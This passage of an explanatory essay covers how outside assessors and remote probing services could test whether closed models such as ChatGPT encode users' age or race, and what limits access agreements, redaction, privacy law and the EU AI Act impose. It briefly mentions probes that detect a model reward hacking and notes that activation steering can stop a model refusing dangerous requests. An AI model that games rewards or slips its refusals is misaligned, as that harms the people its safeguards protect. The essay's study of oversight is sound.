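None of these projects is about demographics. Transluce is the most interesting case because its researchers built the decoder that reads a model's beliefs about its user. The decoder needs activations, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to text from the models and documents from the company. Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models. Its revealed-belief method requires only text, so the team could in principle apply it and also search the raw reasoning for mentions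 of the user. Zhong and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning.

Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, is the only one of the four whose published role involves reading OpenAI's models internally. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that Goodfire's access includes internal signals during training. For *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire's researchers trained probes to detect when a model is cheating on a task to earn a reward. A probe for the user's age would work the same way, with different labels.

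Goodfire is the assessor best equipped to look for a demographic representation, but it has the weakest claim to independence and is under the least pressure to tell the public what it finds. It plans to publish some findings, but its results go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with the startup several times over the summer, and that Anthropic is one of its backers.

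### How much an assessor may say

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives a good idea of what to expect from an embedded assessment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

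Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentioned to Apollo's team that an age probe works well on a current model. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would learn that the company had withheld something, but not whether the probe works.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent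 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and often approves who is on the team.

For studying demographics, the narrow scope matters more than the missing staff messages. An assessor could build an age probe without the messages, using conversations, labels, activations and computing time, but would need an agreement that covers demographics. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so even a refused request would leave a useful record.

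METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The report, which METR wrote for Anthropic separately from the embedded team's project, is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could help others go faster.

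A demographic finding would probably survive redaction better. A statement such as "The model's activations predict whether a user is over 64, with an accuracy of 0.81 against 0.70 for a word count" reveals nothing about how to build a model. The layer, the size of the activations and the training data behind the result might be redacted, and other researchers would need them, as well as access to the same model, to repeat it. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

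Assessors' funding is another concern. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though KSL notes that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot. Anthropic does pay Accenture, the consulting firm whose AI business was its first embedded evaluator, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Even an unpaid assessor needs the company to invite it back. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what assessors write. Both companies dispute parts of that description.

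An assessor's positive finding still has value. If METR or Transluce reported that an age direction changes a model's laptop advice, its host would not welcome the finding, which is a reason to believe it. A report that found no such direction would need more support, because the assessor might have searched too briefly or lacked access to the right layer.

### Sending the analysis instead of the researcher

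A developer could also let outsiders run experiments remotely. The researcher writes the analysis, and the developer runs it on the model and returns only the agreed results. This is one form of *structured access*, in which the developer keeps the weights and controls what people can do with the model. It gives researchers less access than the "de facto white-box" arrangement described by Casper and colleagues, because they may not see any activations.

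The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already hosts large open models and runs code that researchers send to read or change activations at chosen layers. No comparable public service exists for ChatGPT or Claude.

A remote study of whether a closed model represents age could work like this:

1. The researcher sends conversations along with each user's self-reported age group, and specifies which conversations are for training and which are for testing.
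2. She chooses the layers by relative depth, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, so the developer needn't reveal how many layers there are.
3. The server runs the model on each conversation, trains a probe at each depth, and returns the probe's score for every test conversation.
4. At home, she trains a word-counting classifier on the same training conversations and checks whether the probe does better.

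Returning scores instead of activations leaks far less information. For the 8,011 PRISM conversations and a model with 4,096 numbers per list, the activations at one layer would come to almost 33 million numbers. The scores would come to at most 8,011, and the researcher needs them individually to compare the probe's scores with, for example, the exercise advice the same users received.

The server should also keep the probe's weights. If the researcher could supply her own weights θ, each score would give her one known weighted sum of the activations. With 4,096 suitable sets of weights, she could solve for the whole list h. The developer could prevent this by training the probes itself or by limiting how many scores it returns for each conversation.

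To show that the model uses the pattern, the server must steer the model in a second exchange and return only the laptop recommendations. It steers along the pattern's direction and, as a control, along random directions. A developer would probably restrict which directions people could use and how strongly, since steering can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

A researcher who receives only scores from a company's server would have to trust that server, though she can hide checks among her labels. If she assigns one label by tossing a coin, the probe should score about 50% on it. If another label records whether the message contains "grandson", the probe should score close to 100% at a token that comes soon after the word. These checks would catch a broken analysis but wouldn't reveal that the company had run a different model. Goyal and colleagues' test for a cheating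 host depended on activations, which this kind of service withholds. An embedded assessor could watch the analysis run, so the service and the assessor would work well together.

### Protecting the people in the data

The labels are sensitive. To test for race, the researcher would have to send a company real people's conversations along with their race, which the GDPR specially protects. She could include only people who have agreed to this. If *secure enclaves* (hardware designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading the data) become efficient enough, she could instead run the study inside one. Artificial conversations avoid the privacy problem, but they have the weaknesses that Garg found in the dashboard study.

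Running the analysis on the developer's own customers would give the most realistic result, but it is also the riskiest option, because even a service that returns only averages can reveal one person's score. Suppose a researcher asks for the average age score of 100 users including Ruth and gets 0.310, then asks for the average for the other 99 and gets 0.304. The totals are 31.0 and 30.1, so Ruth's score is about 0.90, and the researcher has learned that the model treats her as old.

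Requiring large groups doesn't prevent this, since both groups are large, but having the server add random noise to each average does. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the averages are still accurate to about 0.02, but the researcher's estimate of Ruth's score has a standard error of 1.4, which makes it useless for a number between 0 and 1. The server would also have to limit repeated queries, because averaging many noisy answers would cancel the noise.

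### What European law lets regulators demand

All these arrangements are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026.

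Article 92 doesn't mention activations, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. It is less clear whether the Commission would use this power to study what a model assumes about its users. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights, which could include large-scale discrimination. But discrimination is not among the four risks that signatories to the Act's accompanying code of practice must always assess, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

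The code also has signatories give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to the models' written reasoning where it exists, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. This access is still limited to text, but it would help with the self-report problem, because a version trained less heavily to refuse might state an age or income that the public product won't.

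An individual researcher can't invoke Article 92 herself. The GDPR's right of access probably won't help Ruth much either. Dash and colleagues' donors used it to get their chat histories, but a company has little reason to store the activations from a chat once the reply is finished. To learn what a closed model computed from her message, Ruth would need someone inside the company to run the model on it again.
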